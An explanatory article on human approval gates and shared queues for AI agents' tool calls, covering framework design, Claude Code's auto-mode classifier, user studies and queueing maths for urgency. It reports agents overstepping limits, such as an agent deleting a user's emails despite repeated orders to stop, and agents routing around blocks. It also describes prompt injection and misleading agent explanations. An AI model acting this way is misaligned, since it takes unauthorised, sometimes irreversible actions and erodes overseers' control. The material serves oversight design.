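# Approval queues for AI agent actions: urgency, decision context and rubber-stamping

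## What an approval queue is and how a request passes through it

An approval queue is the set of actions that AI agents have proposed and that software holds until a person decides on them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. For example, a support agent might read a customer's message, look up the order, cancel it and write back. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are pieces of software that take inputs and perform an action, such as running a command or sending an email. Each use of a tool is a tool call. An approval gate is the point in the software where a tool call waits until a person, called the approver, allows or denies it.

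Developers build such gates because agents make mistakes and sometimes overreach, meaning they do more than the user asked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) scripts an example in which an assistant handling a user's trip to the airport tries to add $12 of travel insurance the user didn't ask for. One person can watch one such assistant, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on a single internal platform.

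### From proposal to answer

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, shows a request's path through a small example of a support agent with a tool that cancels orders.

A customer asks to cancel order 123. The model produces a tool call containing the tool's name and one input, the order number. Before running the call, the software checks whether the developer has marked this tool as needing approval. The developer has, so the software records an interruption and does not cancel the order. The run stops, and the application receives a list of pending calls and the run's state, which contains everything the software needs to resume the run later.

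Because the state is saved, no program has to keep running while the approver decides. OpenAI suggests storing the pending work in a database or a queue and loading it again when the decision arrives. The approval request (the held call plus whatever the application shows about it) now waits with any others.

What the approver can do with it depends on the software. LangChain, a company whose open-source libraries are a common way to build agents, provides for four answers:

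- Approve: the call runs exactly as the agent proposed it.
- Edit: the approver changes the inputs first, say from order 123 to order 132. By default the software adds a note so that the model knows a person replaced the call. LangChain advises small edits only, since a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again.
- Reject: the tool does not run, and the model receives the refusal with the approver's feedback.
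- Respond: the approver's words go back to the model as the tool's result. This is for tools whose whole purpose is to ask a person something.

LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model treats the message as the result of a successful call. If an agent proposes cancelling an order and the approver uses "respond" to say "no, leave that order alone", the agent treats the reply as confirmation that the order was cancelled. None of the options is designed for an approver who wants to ask a question before deciding, such as whether the parcel has left. The closest is to reject the call and give the question as feedback, which the agent can look into before proposing the call again.

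Once the approver answers, the software loads the saved state and continues the same run. Circumstances may have changed during the wait. If the parcel has left the warehouse, the approved cancellation no longer makes sense. LangChain therefore tells developers to check prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before the action runs.

A request may also go unanswered. LangChain's pause lasts indefinitely unless the developer sets a deadline. In its advice on cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends treating a review that times out as a refusal, which engineers call failing closed. The action does not happen in either case, but a refusal lets the agent try something else, while a request without a deadline can hold up the task permanently.

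### A prompt to one user, and a queue that staff share

The same pause occurs in two different situations. In one, a programmer is at a screen while a coding agent works, and a prompt appears for the programmer to approve or reject the agent's next command. The programmer set the task, remembers it, has probably watched the last few steps, and is the one who has to wait if approval is delayed. There is seldom more than one request waiting, so nobody has to put requests in order.

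In a shared queue, staff review requests from many agents working on tasks that other people set. An approver who opens the request to cancel order 123 knows what the customer wrote and what the agent has already done only if the request includes that information. Requests from unrelated tasks arrive together, and somebody has to decide which to review first. The person waiting for the result may be a customer who doesn't know that an approver is involved.

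Cloudflare, which sells a platform for running agents, gives "minutes" as the typical wait when a tool call pauses for the user's answer, and "months or years" for an approval step in a longer business process. Yan's participants each supervised one simulated agent on a task they had just read about, so the study covers prompts rather than shared queues. Its findings about attention may also apply to shared queues, but the approvers there start with less knowledge of the task.

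### What the frameworks supply

LangGraph, LangChain's library for long-running agents, has a function called interrupt() that a developer can place anywhere in a program. When the program reaches it, the function raises an exception, LangGraph catches it, and a component called a checkpointer saves the program's state to storage under an identifier. To continue, the application calls the program again with the same identifier and the approver's answer, which interrupt() then returns.

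When the program resumes, it reruns the current step from the beginning rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. If the step created a refund record before asking for approval, it creates another once the approval arrives. LangChain recommends putting such code after the interrupt, or writing it so that running it again changes nothing.

A similar problem affects gates that stop only some calls. A developer can write a test that uses a call's inputs to decide whether a person needs to review it, and the software runs that test again when it resumes. If the second result differs, perhaps because the test depends on the time of day, the tool runs even if the approver rejected the call, though the gate can still appear to work on the approver's screen. LangChain documents this problem and requires the test to be consistent.

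In OpenAI's kit, each tool has a needsApproval setting, which is either a plain yes or a function that examines the inputs. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide explains that requests from nested agents appear in one common list, and that an approver can answer some of them while the rest stay pending. The approver can also make an answer last for the rest of the run, so that the same tool needs no further approval. When an agent operates a computer screen, one approval can cover a sequence of actions, such as moving the mouse and clicking, so the number of approvals can be lower than the number of actions.

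The pause also doesn't guarantee that a person decides anything. OpenAI's order-cancelling sample prints a message that the call requires approval, then automatically approves every pending call in a loop. The loop is only a placeholder, and the sample in the fuller guide prompts someone at the terminal for a yes or no, but the software treats both kinds of approval identically.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, leaves more open. Under its revision of 28 July 2026, there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny tool calls, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The protocol also does not prescribe how users interact with tools. It offers a convenient place for an approval gate, however, because every call passes from the agent to a tool server as a message. Yan built a proxy, a program that sits between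 the two, checks each call against the user's rules, and then forwards it, blocks it or asks for approval.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calls the approval gate a commodity because frameworks already give developers a way to pause an action, and says the hard part is deciding which actions to stop. Usually, rules first forbid some actions and allow others, so that only the rest reach a person. The documentation from LangChain and OpenAI leaves the remaining design choices to whoever builds the application, including the order of the requests, what the approver sees, and how many approvers there are.

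### Why "confirm before acting" is not a gate

Many users tell the agent to ask first instead of using an approval queue. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to" (her post, quoted in Willison, 2026). This approach had worked on a small test inbox.

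The agent started deleting emails when it worked on the real inbox. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, writing "Do not do that" a minute later, telling it to stop at 6:02, and repeating this in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident-database entry with a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake".

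Yue's explanation is compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation exceeds that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary. By her account, the inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction was lost in the process. Even if she is wrong about the cause, the weakness remains, because her instruction and her orders to stop were just part of the text the model reads. A model may follow such text nearly every time, but when it doesn't, nothing else in the system stops the action. Yan also concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

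A gate sits outside the conversation, so compaction could not have removed it along with Yue's sentence. Had the software required approval for deletions, they would still have waited for her. But OpenClaw was working through terminal commands, so a gate on a tool named "delete email" would not have stopped them. The gate would have had to stop every command or examine what each one did. Yue could then have refused the command about 15 February, but she could not have learned from its text alone how many messages she would delete by approving it with a single click.

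### A running example, and six terms

Suppose that a company runs 40 agents and that each makes 20 tool calls an hour, 800 calls in all. Rules settle 95% of them. The other 5%, which is 40 requests an hour, go to one approver, who needs 75 seconds for each. The figures are invented, but they are convenient to work with:

40 × 75 seconds = 3,000 seconds = 50 minutes of work in every hour

The approver is thus busy about 83% of the time, a share known as utilisation. That leaves ten minutes free each hour, but some requests will still have to wait because they do not arrive evenly spaced. If all 800 calls needed human review, an hour's calls would take 16 hours and 40 minutes to review, so the company would need 17 approvers working without a break.

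Some of those 40 requests are more urgent or more severe than others. Urgency is how fast the harm grows while a request is left undecided. A request to restart a shop's failed checkout is urgent because every minute loses sales. Severity is how much harm a wrong approval would do. Paying a large invoice to a fraudster is severe, while buying the $25 airport lounge pass that Yan's simulated assistant tries to buy is not. A severe request may not be urgent. For example, a request to delete old files can wait until next week, but approving it would do serious harm if those files were the only copy of the accounts.

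Reversibility is how completely and easily somebody can undo an action. An email in the trash folder can be recovered until the mail service empties the folder. The assistant also proposes permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which could not be recovered. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) sort actions at the gate by reversibility and by impact, which is close to severity. They don't sort by urgency, which becomes important when requests compete for an approver's time.

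The approval rate is the share of all requests that the approver approves, and the catch rate is the share of requests deserving denial that the approver denies. Suppose 2 of the 40 requests deserve denial. An approver who denies one of them and approves everything else has an approval rate of 97.5% and a catch rate of 50%. A perfect approver would have rates of 95% and 100%, and one who approves everything would have rates of 100% and 0%. Because the approval rates of these last two approvers differ by only five percentage points, a high approval rate does not by itself show that an approver is careless. The catch rate is far more informative, but measuring it requires knowing which requests deserved denial, and a log of clicks does not contain that information.

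Rubber-stamping is approving a request without examining it enough to notice a reason to deny it. For example, an approver who has just allowed thirty harmless file deletions might glance at the next request and allow it without seeing that it names the customer backup. This would be rubber-stamping even if the file were harmless, because the term describes how the approver examined the request, not whether the decision was correct. Turan offers a thought experiment in which one guard sends its reviewer five actions a day and another sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action late in the day gets through. Turan goes on to model this behavior, but it is an assumption, not an observation of real reviewers.

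## Deciding which actions go to a person

In the company with 40 agents, software uses rules to decide 95% of tool calls without the approver. Huang and Zhou put such rules in a fixed order. The software first checks the rules that forbid a call, then the rules that allow one, and sends a person only the calls that match neither.

The order matters because rules can overlap. Suppose a developer allows all shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) but forbids recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. A command to delete the folder of customer backups matches both rules, so it is blocked only if the forbidding rule takes priority. Yan's proxy applies the most restrictive matching rule and prompts the user when no rule matches.

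A rule also works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan's proxy uses a language model to sort tools by the kind of action they perform, such as spending or deleting, based on their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action and found that sorting errors let through 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11%, but interrupted the user unnecessarily for 7% of the harmless tools. Most of the misses remained because the model was confident in its wrong answers.

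Allow rules can also be too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many had allowed an interpreter such as Python. An agent with permission to run Python can write and run a program that deletes files, so the rule also allows deletions, which the user may never have considered.

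### Sorting by reversibility and severity

Huang and Zhou don't say how to treat each combination of reversibility and severity, but cases from Anthropic and Yan suggest the following:

- Reversible and minor: overwriting a scratch file, or editing code in a project whose earlier versions the software keeps. An allow rule can cover these.
- Reversible but severe: giving an agent full control of a cloud account when the user asked for read-only access to billing. An administrator can withdraw the access later, but not undo everything that happened in the meantime. A person or a classifier should check this beforehand.
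- Irreversible but minor: permanently deleting an old timesheet, or telling a dinner host that the user is coming. A narrow allow rule is reasonable for the ones a user often requests.
- Irreversible and severe: publishing a company's source code, or deleting rows from the database behind a live service. These need a forbidding rule or a careful approver.

The same command can belong to different classes depending on the circumstances. "git reset --hard" returns a project to its last saved version, which does no harm if the programmer has saved everything but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one is a leak. A rule based only on the command can't distinguish these cases, so Anthropic now gives its classifier the project's current status before a destructive command and checks whether an upload's destination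 is public.

An action's reversibility and severity also don't show whether the user wanted it. An agent that reads a user's bank transactions changes nothing, but the user may still object if they only asked for help with a taxi. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access. They set stricter limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had assigned.

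### How Claude Code's auto mode filters actions

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Auto mode gives most of those decisions to a classifier instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test.

The agent first reads the test file. The read runs immediately because it falls in the first tier, which covers a fixed list of tools that can't change anything. The user's own allow rules also apply in this tier, but auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as the Python rule above. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

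Next, the agent edits the faulty code. Changes to files inside the project folder are the second tier, and the agent also makes these without a check because the programmer can review them later through version control.

The agent then runs the test with a shell command to see whether the fix works. This command goes to the third tier, the classifier, which also handles web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

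Anthropic's classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it is told to lean towards blocking and answers with one word, "block" or "allow". If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering irreversible destruction, sending data outside the company, weakening security, running untrusted code and skipping other people's review. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the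 most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the user hadn't named that job, which could have belonged to a colleague.

In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations so that a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could not sway the classifier. It also removed tool results, because a web page or file can contain prompt injection, which is text planted by an attacker to redirect the agent. Without this information, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for instance, the classifier can't check whether a search returned that name or the agent made it up.

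Anthropic tested two other versions. Adding the agent's explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The company has since given the classifier some facts about the project, such as the status information described above, but still withholds the agent's explanations.

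When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. The limit of 20 catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones and so never reaches 3 in a row.

Letting the agent try again is useful when a block was a mistake, but it can weaken a refusal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject a whole approach, such as anything that requires a password, rather than only a single action. Auto mode comes close to this for data leaks, which the classifier should never approve.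 A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
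| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage corrects most of the false alarms, but it also releases some actions that the first stage was right to stop. In the example company, whose agents make 800 calls an hour, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 68 calls an hour, and the two stages together about 3. With both stages, the share of real overreach that gets through rises from roughly one in fifteen to one in six. Anthropic could block more overreach by using only the first stage, but agents would then lose time on dozens of harmless actions an hour, or people would have to review them.

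In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

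The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. In later tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the result is weak evidence of how often the classifier misses an agent that is merely overeager.

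Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for someone who reviewed every action carefully.

### Where auto mode is now the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Its evidence for the change included a test in which auto mode caught many more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Auto mode remained optional on the Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, though the company planned to change this within about a month.

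On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It also promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default, which suggests that the Enterprise change was not yet complete. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

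### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A classifier can also decide which actions a person should review, rather than which ones to block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode existed. The prototype sent each pending action to a small language model. The model approved the routine 90%, and the prototype sent anything sensitive to a person for review through the messaging service Slack.

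Nuro's engineers disliked answering constant prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks. The engineer who built the prototype dropped it once auto mode became available. Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, gives no error rates for the prototype, so we can't tell whether it or auto mode made better decisions.

A filter like Nuro's leaves people far more to review than auto mode does. If the example company passed all 800 hourly calls through such a filter, 80 would reach the approver. At 75 seconds each, they would take 100 minutes to review every hour, too much for one person. Auto mode creates almost no queue because it returns blocked actions to the agent, but this means a person rarely gets to correct the classifier.

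The engineers in Vorwerck's article still keep some decisions for themselves. Nuro's engineers forbid recursive deletion, and the engineer who built the prototype reviews each action when Claude comments on a colleague's code for him. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks every call when an agent works on live infrastructure. All these actions can affect other people before anyone can reverse them.

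### When users write the rules

In principle, users could avoid both constant prompts and a classifier's mistakes by writing their own rules in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

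Yan compared three designs. In one, participants approved or denied every action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions before the study and allowed 8 of them, leaving participants to decide on the other 10. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

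| | Every action approved by hand | Model review | Users' standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimated that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval by hand (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approval by hand remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions in all three designs, and the time saved by standing rules was not statistically significant.

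The model passed all 7 overreaching actions to the participants, so the figure for model review reflects people's decisions, not how well a model blocks overreach. The first two designs mainly compare people who answered 18 prompts with people who answered 10, and the shorter list did not make people noticeably stricter.

The standing rules failed mainly because they decided so few cases. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". Of the 245 overreaching actions, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who denied 66 and approved 133. In total, 148 overreaching actions went ahead.

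Participants had some reason to choose "ask". Three of the categories contained both useful actions and overreach, so a firm rule would have been wrong in some cases, and "never" rules did block 11 actions that the tasks required. But this doesn't explain the choices about private data, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" even though both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. They didn't know what would come up that day, and keeping the decision open may have seemed safer.

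It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much more when prompted. Some of the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. This explains at most part of the difference, because even if every overreaching action that didn't lead to a prompt had been refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, still above the 40.3% rate among participants who decided on every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already taken precautions, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

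Nobody's real money or data was at stake in the study, and one short session can't show how people behave after months of use. The four categories were broad, and people might commit to narrower rules, such as a spending limit. Some of the overreach was also mild. Of the 109 people prompted about the assistant calling the airport to confirm a flight, 98 approved the call, and many may simply have wanted it.

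The groups were not fully random either. Yan assigned the first 100 respondents at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller than the others. These later recruits could have differed from everyone else, so Yan repeated the analysis without them, which left only 16 people in that group. The gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points against approval by hand and 19.0 against model review, so the late recruitment probably did not cause the result.

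### Asking about a plan, or at checkpoints

All these designs treat each action separately. An agent can instead present its whole plan for approval before it starts. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that participants used in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), lets the user review a step-by-step summary of the task first. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. However, a user who approves "arrange the trip to the airport" has not seen the $12 insurance that the agent may add later. To stop that purchase, the software would still have to compare each action with the plan.

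An agent can also pause at checkpoints during the task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked checking the result only at the end, but one also said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". When the result was wrong, participants usually went back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest.

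Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to check. If every step has the same chance *p* of being correct, then *n* steps contain no mistake with probability *pⁿ*. In their shopping task, each of 8 steps had an 87.5% chance of success, so the agent would complete the whole task correctly only about 34% of the time. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds up:

expected time = time to check + (chance of no mistake × time to finish from there) + (chance of a mistake × time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish)

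The third term is an average over every step at which the first mistake could occur. Frequent checks increase the first term, but with long gaps between checks, mistakes take longer to find and repair. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the total.

The researchers then tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Average time per task was 264.7 seconds when people checked only at the end and 228.9 seconds with checkpoints, a 13.54% reduction, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so the saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent.

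No group in the experiment approved every action or only a plan, so the results can't show that checkpoints are better than either. The experiment also measured only time. By the time the agent reaches a checkpoint, it has already acted. That is fine if it put the wrong item in a shopping basket, but if it sent a confidential email, finding the mistake two steps later doesn't help. Checkpoints therefore suit reversible work, while irreversible actions still need approval beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

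### What existing systems offer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users control an agent's permissions and reports on tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial products often made users choose between frequent prompts and review by a model they could barely inspect or control. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, for instance, users had to approve every action that a permission covered and couldn't approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions.

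Settings also did not always work as their names suggested. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval" for email drafts, the software sometimes created a draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. A draft is easy to delete, but the user had chosen to review it first. The products' code is private and changes often, so these observations describe particular versions.

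Only 6 of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two others learn from users' decisions without offering a way to reverse what they have learned. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, which the user would confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. If a tired user has approved ten messages without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would let the eleventh go out without a prompt.

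## Ordering requests by urgency

The benefit of putting urgent requests at the top of a shared queue depends on how busy the approver is and how many requests count as urgent.

### Urgent and severe requests

Agents' requests come in all four combinations of urgency and severity:

| | A wrong approval does little harm | A wrong approval does grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each minute of delay is costly | Restart a shop's failed checkout | Restore the shop's live database from last night's backup during an outage |
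| Delay costs almost nothing | Rename a folder of old reports | Delete old files that may be the only copy of the accounts |

The restart needs a fast answer and little reading. The folder and the deletion can both wait, so the approver has time to read the deletion request carefully. The restore is harder because the shop loses sales while the approver reads, but restoring the backup would erase every order since last night. If the fault lies elsewhere, the shop would lose those orders without fixing the problem.

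An urgency ordering puts the restore first. This determines only when the approver starts reading, but each further minute prolongs the outage and delays everybody else in the queue. The pressure to decide quickly is therefore high even though a mistake would be grave. More reading is worthwhile if:

chance that the request is bad × increase in the chance of noticing × harm of a wrong approval > extra minutes × delay cost per minute of everything waiting

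Suppose one restore request in twenty is a mistake that would cost $20,000, and three more minutes of reading raise the chance of noticing it from 50% to 90%. The reading is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $400. If the outage costs $50 a minute and the other waiting requests cost a total of $10 a minute, the reading costs 3 × $60 = $180, so the approver should keep reading. If the outage cost $200 a minute, the reading would cost $630 and a quick decision would be better. These figures are invented, but they show why urgency alone can't determine how long to read. Urgency affects only the cost of delay, which has to be weighed against the severity of a possible mistake.

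The approver can sometimes avoid this choice by asking for a less drastic action. If the agent restores the backup as a separate copy and keeps the damaged database, the shop can reopen without losing last night's orders for good.

### How long requests wait

The example company's approver receives 40 requests an hour and needs 75 seconds for each on average, enough for 48 an hour. To work out the waits, assume that requests arrive at random moments and that the approver takes them in order of arrival. Odoni (2006), in *Queueing Systems*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives the standard formula, which can be written as:

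*W* = *S* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *C*²) / 2

*W* is the average wait before a review begins, and *S* is the average review time. *ρ* (rho) is the utilisation, which is the arrival rate *λ* (lambda) divided by the rate *μ* (mu) at which the approver can review requests. *C* measures how much review times vary and equals their standard deviation divided by their average.

If review times follow an exponential distribution, most are short, about one in seven is more than twice the average, and *C* is 1. The last factor is then also 1. With *ρ* = 40/48 = 0.83, the average wait is 75 seconds × 5, or 6.25 minutes.

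At 46 requests an hour, utilisation is 0.96 and the wait is 75 seconds × 23, or 28.75 minutes. A 15% increase in requests has made the wait more than four times as long. Odoni shows the same effect for an airport runway where aircraft also take 75 seconds on average. At 45 aircraft an hour, 1% more traffic lengthens the average wait by about 19%, from 625 to 743 seconds.

If the approver spends 60 seconds on each request instead of 75, the average wait falls from 6.25 minutes to 2 at 40 requests an hour, and from 28.75 minutes to 3.3 at 46. This reduction is a strong incentive to skim. A manager can see the shorter queue immediately, but may not learn for months, if ever, which bad requests the approver let through.

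Less variation in review times also shortens the queue. The runway's service times have a standard deviation of only 25 seconds. If the approver's reviews were that regular, the average wait at 40 an hour would be about 3.5 minutes, even if the average reading time stayed the same. A few very long reviews lengthen the queue because every request behind them has to wait.

### Giving urgent requests their own class

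In the simplest priority system, the approver takes the oldest urgent request first and reviews other requests only when no urgent ones are waiting. The approver finishes the current review even if a more urgent request arrives, which makes the system non-preemptive. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954) derived the average waits for such a system, using the example of urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel.

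Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, builds up the formula from what a new request has to wait for. Let *R* be the average time left on the review in progress, counting zero when the approver is free. An urgent request waits for *R*, then for the urgent requests already in the queue. If urgent requests take up a share *ρ₁* of the approver's time and wait *W₁* on average, reviewing the ones ahead takes *ρ₁W₁*. So *W₁* = *R* + *ρ₁W₁*, which gives:

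*W₁* = *R* / (1 − *ρ₁*)

Any other request waits for all of that, for the non-urgent requests ahead of it, and for urgent ones that arrive later and overtake it. If non-urgent requests take up a share *ρ₂* of the approver's time, their average wait is:

*W₂* = *R* / ((1 − *ρ₁*) × (1 − *ρ₁* − *ρ₂*))

In the example, the approver is busy 83% of the time. With exponential review times, a review in progress has another 75 seconds to go on average, however long it has already taken. *R* is therefore 0.83 × 75 seconds, or about 1.04 minutes. The waits then depend on how many requests count as urgent:

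| Share marked urgent | Average wait if urgent | Average wait if not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| 50% | 1.8 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| 90% | 4.2 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 100% | 6.25 minutes | no such requests |

The average wait across all requests is 6.25 minutes in every row. When urgent requests take as long to review as the rest, putting them first only makes the other requests wait longer so that urgent ones wait less.

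Reviewing urgent requests first is worthwhile when they make up 10% of the total. The four urgent requests each hour wait about five minutes less each, and the other 36 wait about half a minute longer each.

Giving urgent requests priority can also hide an overload. In a one-page correction, *Priority Assignment*, Cobham (1955) withdrew a claim that the formula still holds when more work arrives than the system can handle. Odoni gives a version that holds in that case. If the company's agents sent 60 requests an hour, 6 of them urgent, the urgent ones would still wait only 1.4 minutes on average. The backlog of other requests would grow by 12 an hour without limit, but an approver who looked only at the urgent ones might think that all was well.

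### When too many requests are urgent

When 10% of requests are marked urgent, marking a routine request urgent cuts its wait by 5.7 minutes, from 6.8 to about 1.1. When 90% are marked, it cuts the wait by 20.8 minutes. The incentive to use the label therefore grows as more people use it, until every request is marked urgent and reviewers are again handling requests in order of arrival.

However, a high share of urgent requests isn't always a sign of abuse. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs*, a mathematical paper on queues where some customers lose more by waiting than others, finds that when customers are divided into two classes under heavy load, the higher class may best include "practically all" of them. This makes sense if the few left out hardly mind waiting. Renaming a folder of old reports can wait 25 minutes, and moving such requests to the back saves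 everybody else about two minutes. But the urgent label then means only "not trivial", so picking out the failed checkout would need a third class.

*Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) describes a simulated hospital clinic in which an AI system reassessed patients while they waited. Under fixed rules, 36 patients were classed as high urgency, and they waited 1.1 minutes on average. The AI system raised that number to about 178, and their average wait was 52.2 minutes, longer than the 31.8 minutes that patients waited when the clinic ignored urgency altogether. According to the paper, the new labels were correct, since many of these patients had been wrongly classed as low urgency. If so, the clinic had too few doctors for its urgent patients, which better labels alone could not fix.

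### Who should assign urgency

An agent can describe what is holding up its task, but it usually can't compare this with the other tasks in the queue. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make it claim an emergency. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) warns that a model may write a calm explanation for a dangerous command. Joshi therefore wants the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and asks for approvals, to show its own warning before the agent's words. A model could just as easily write an alarming explanation for a trivial command, which is a good reason not to order requests by its wording.

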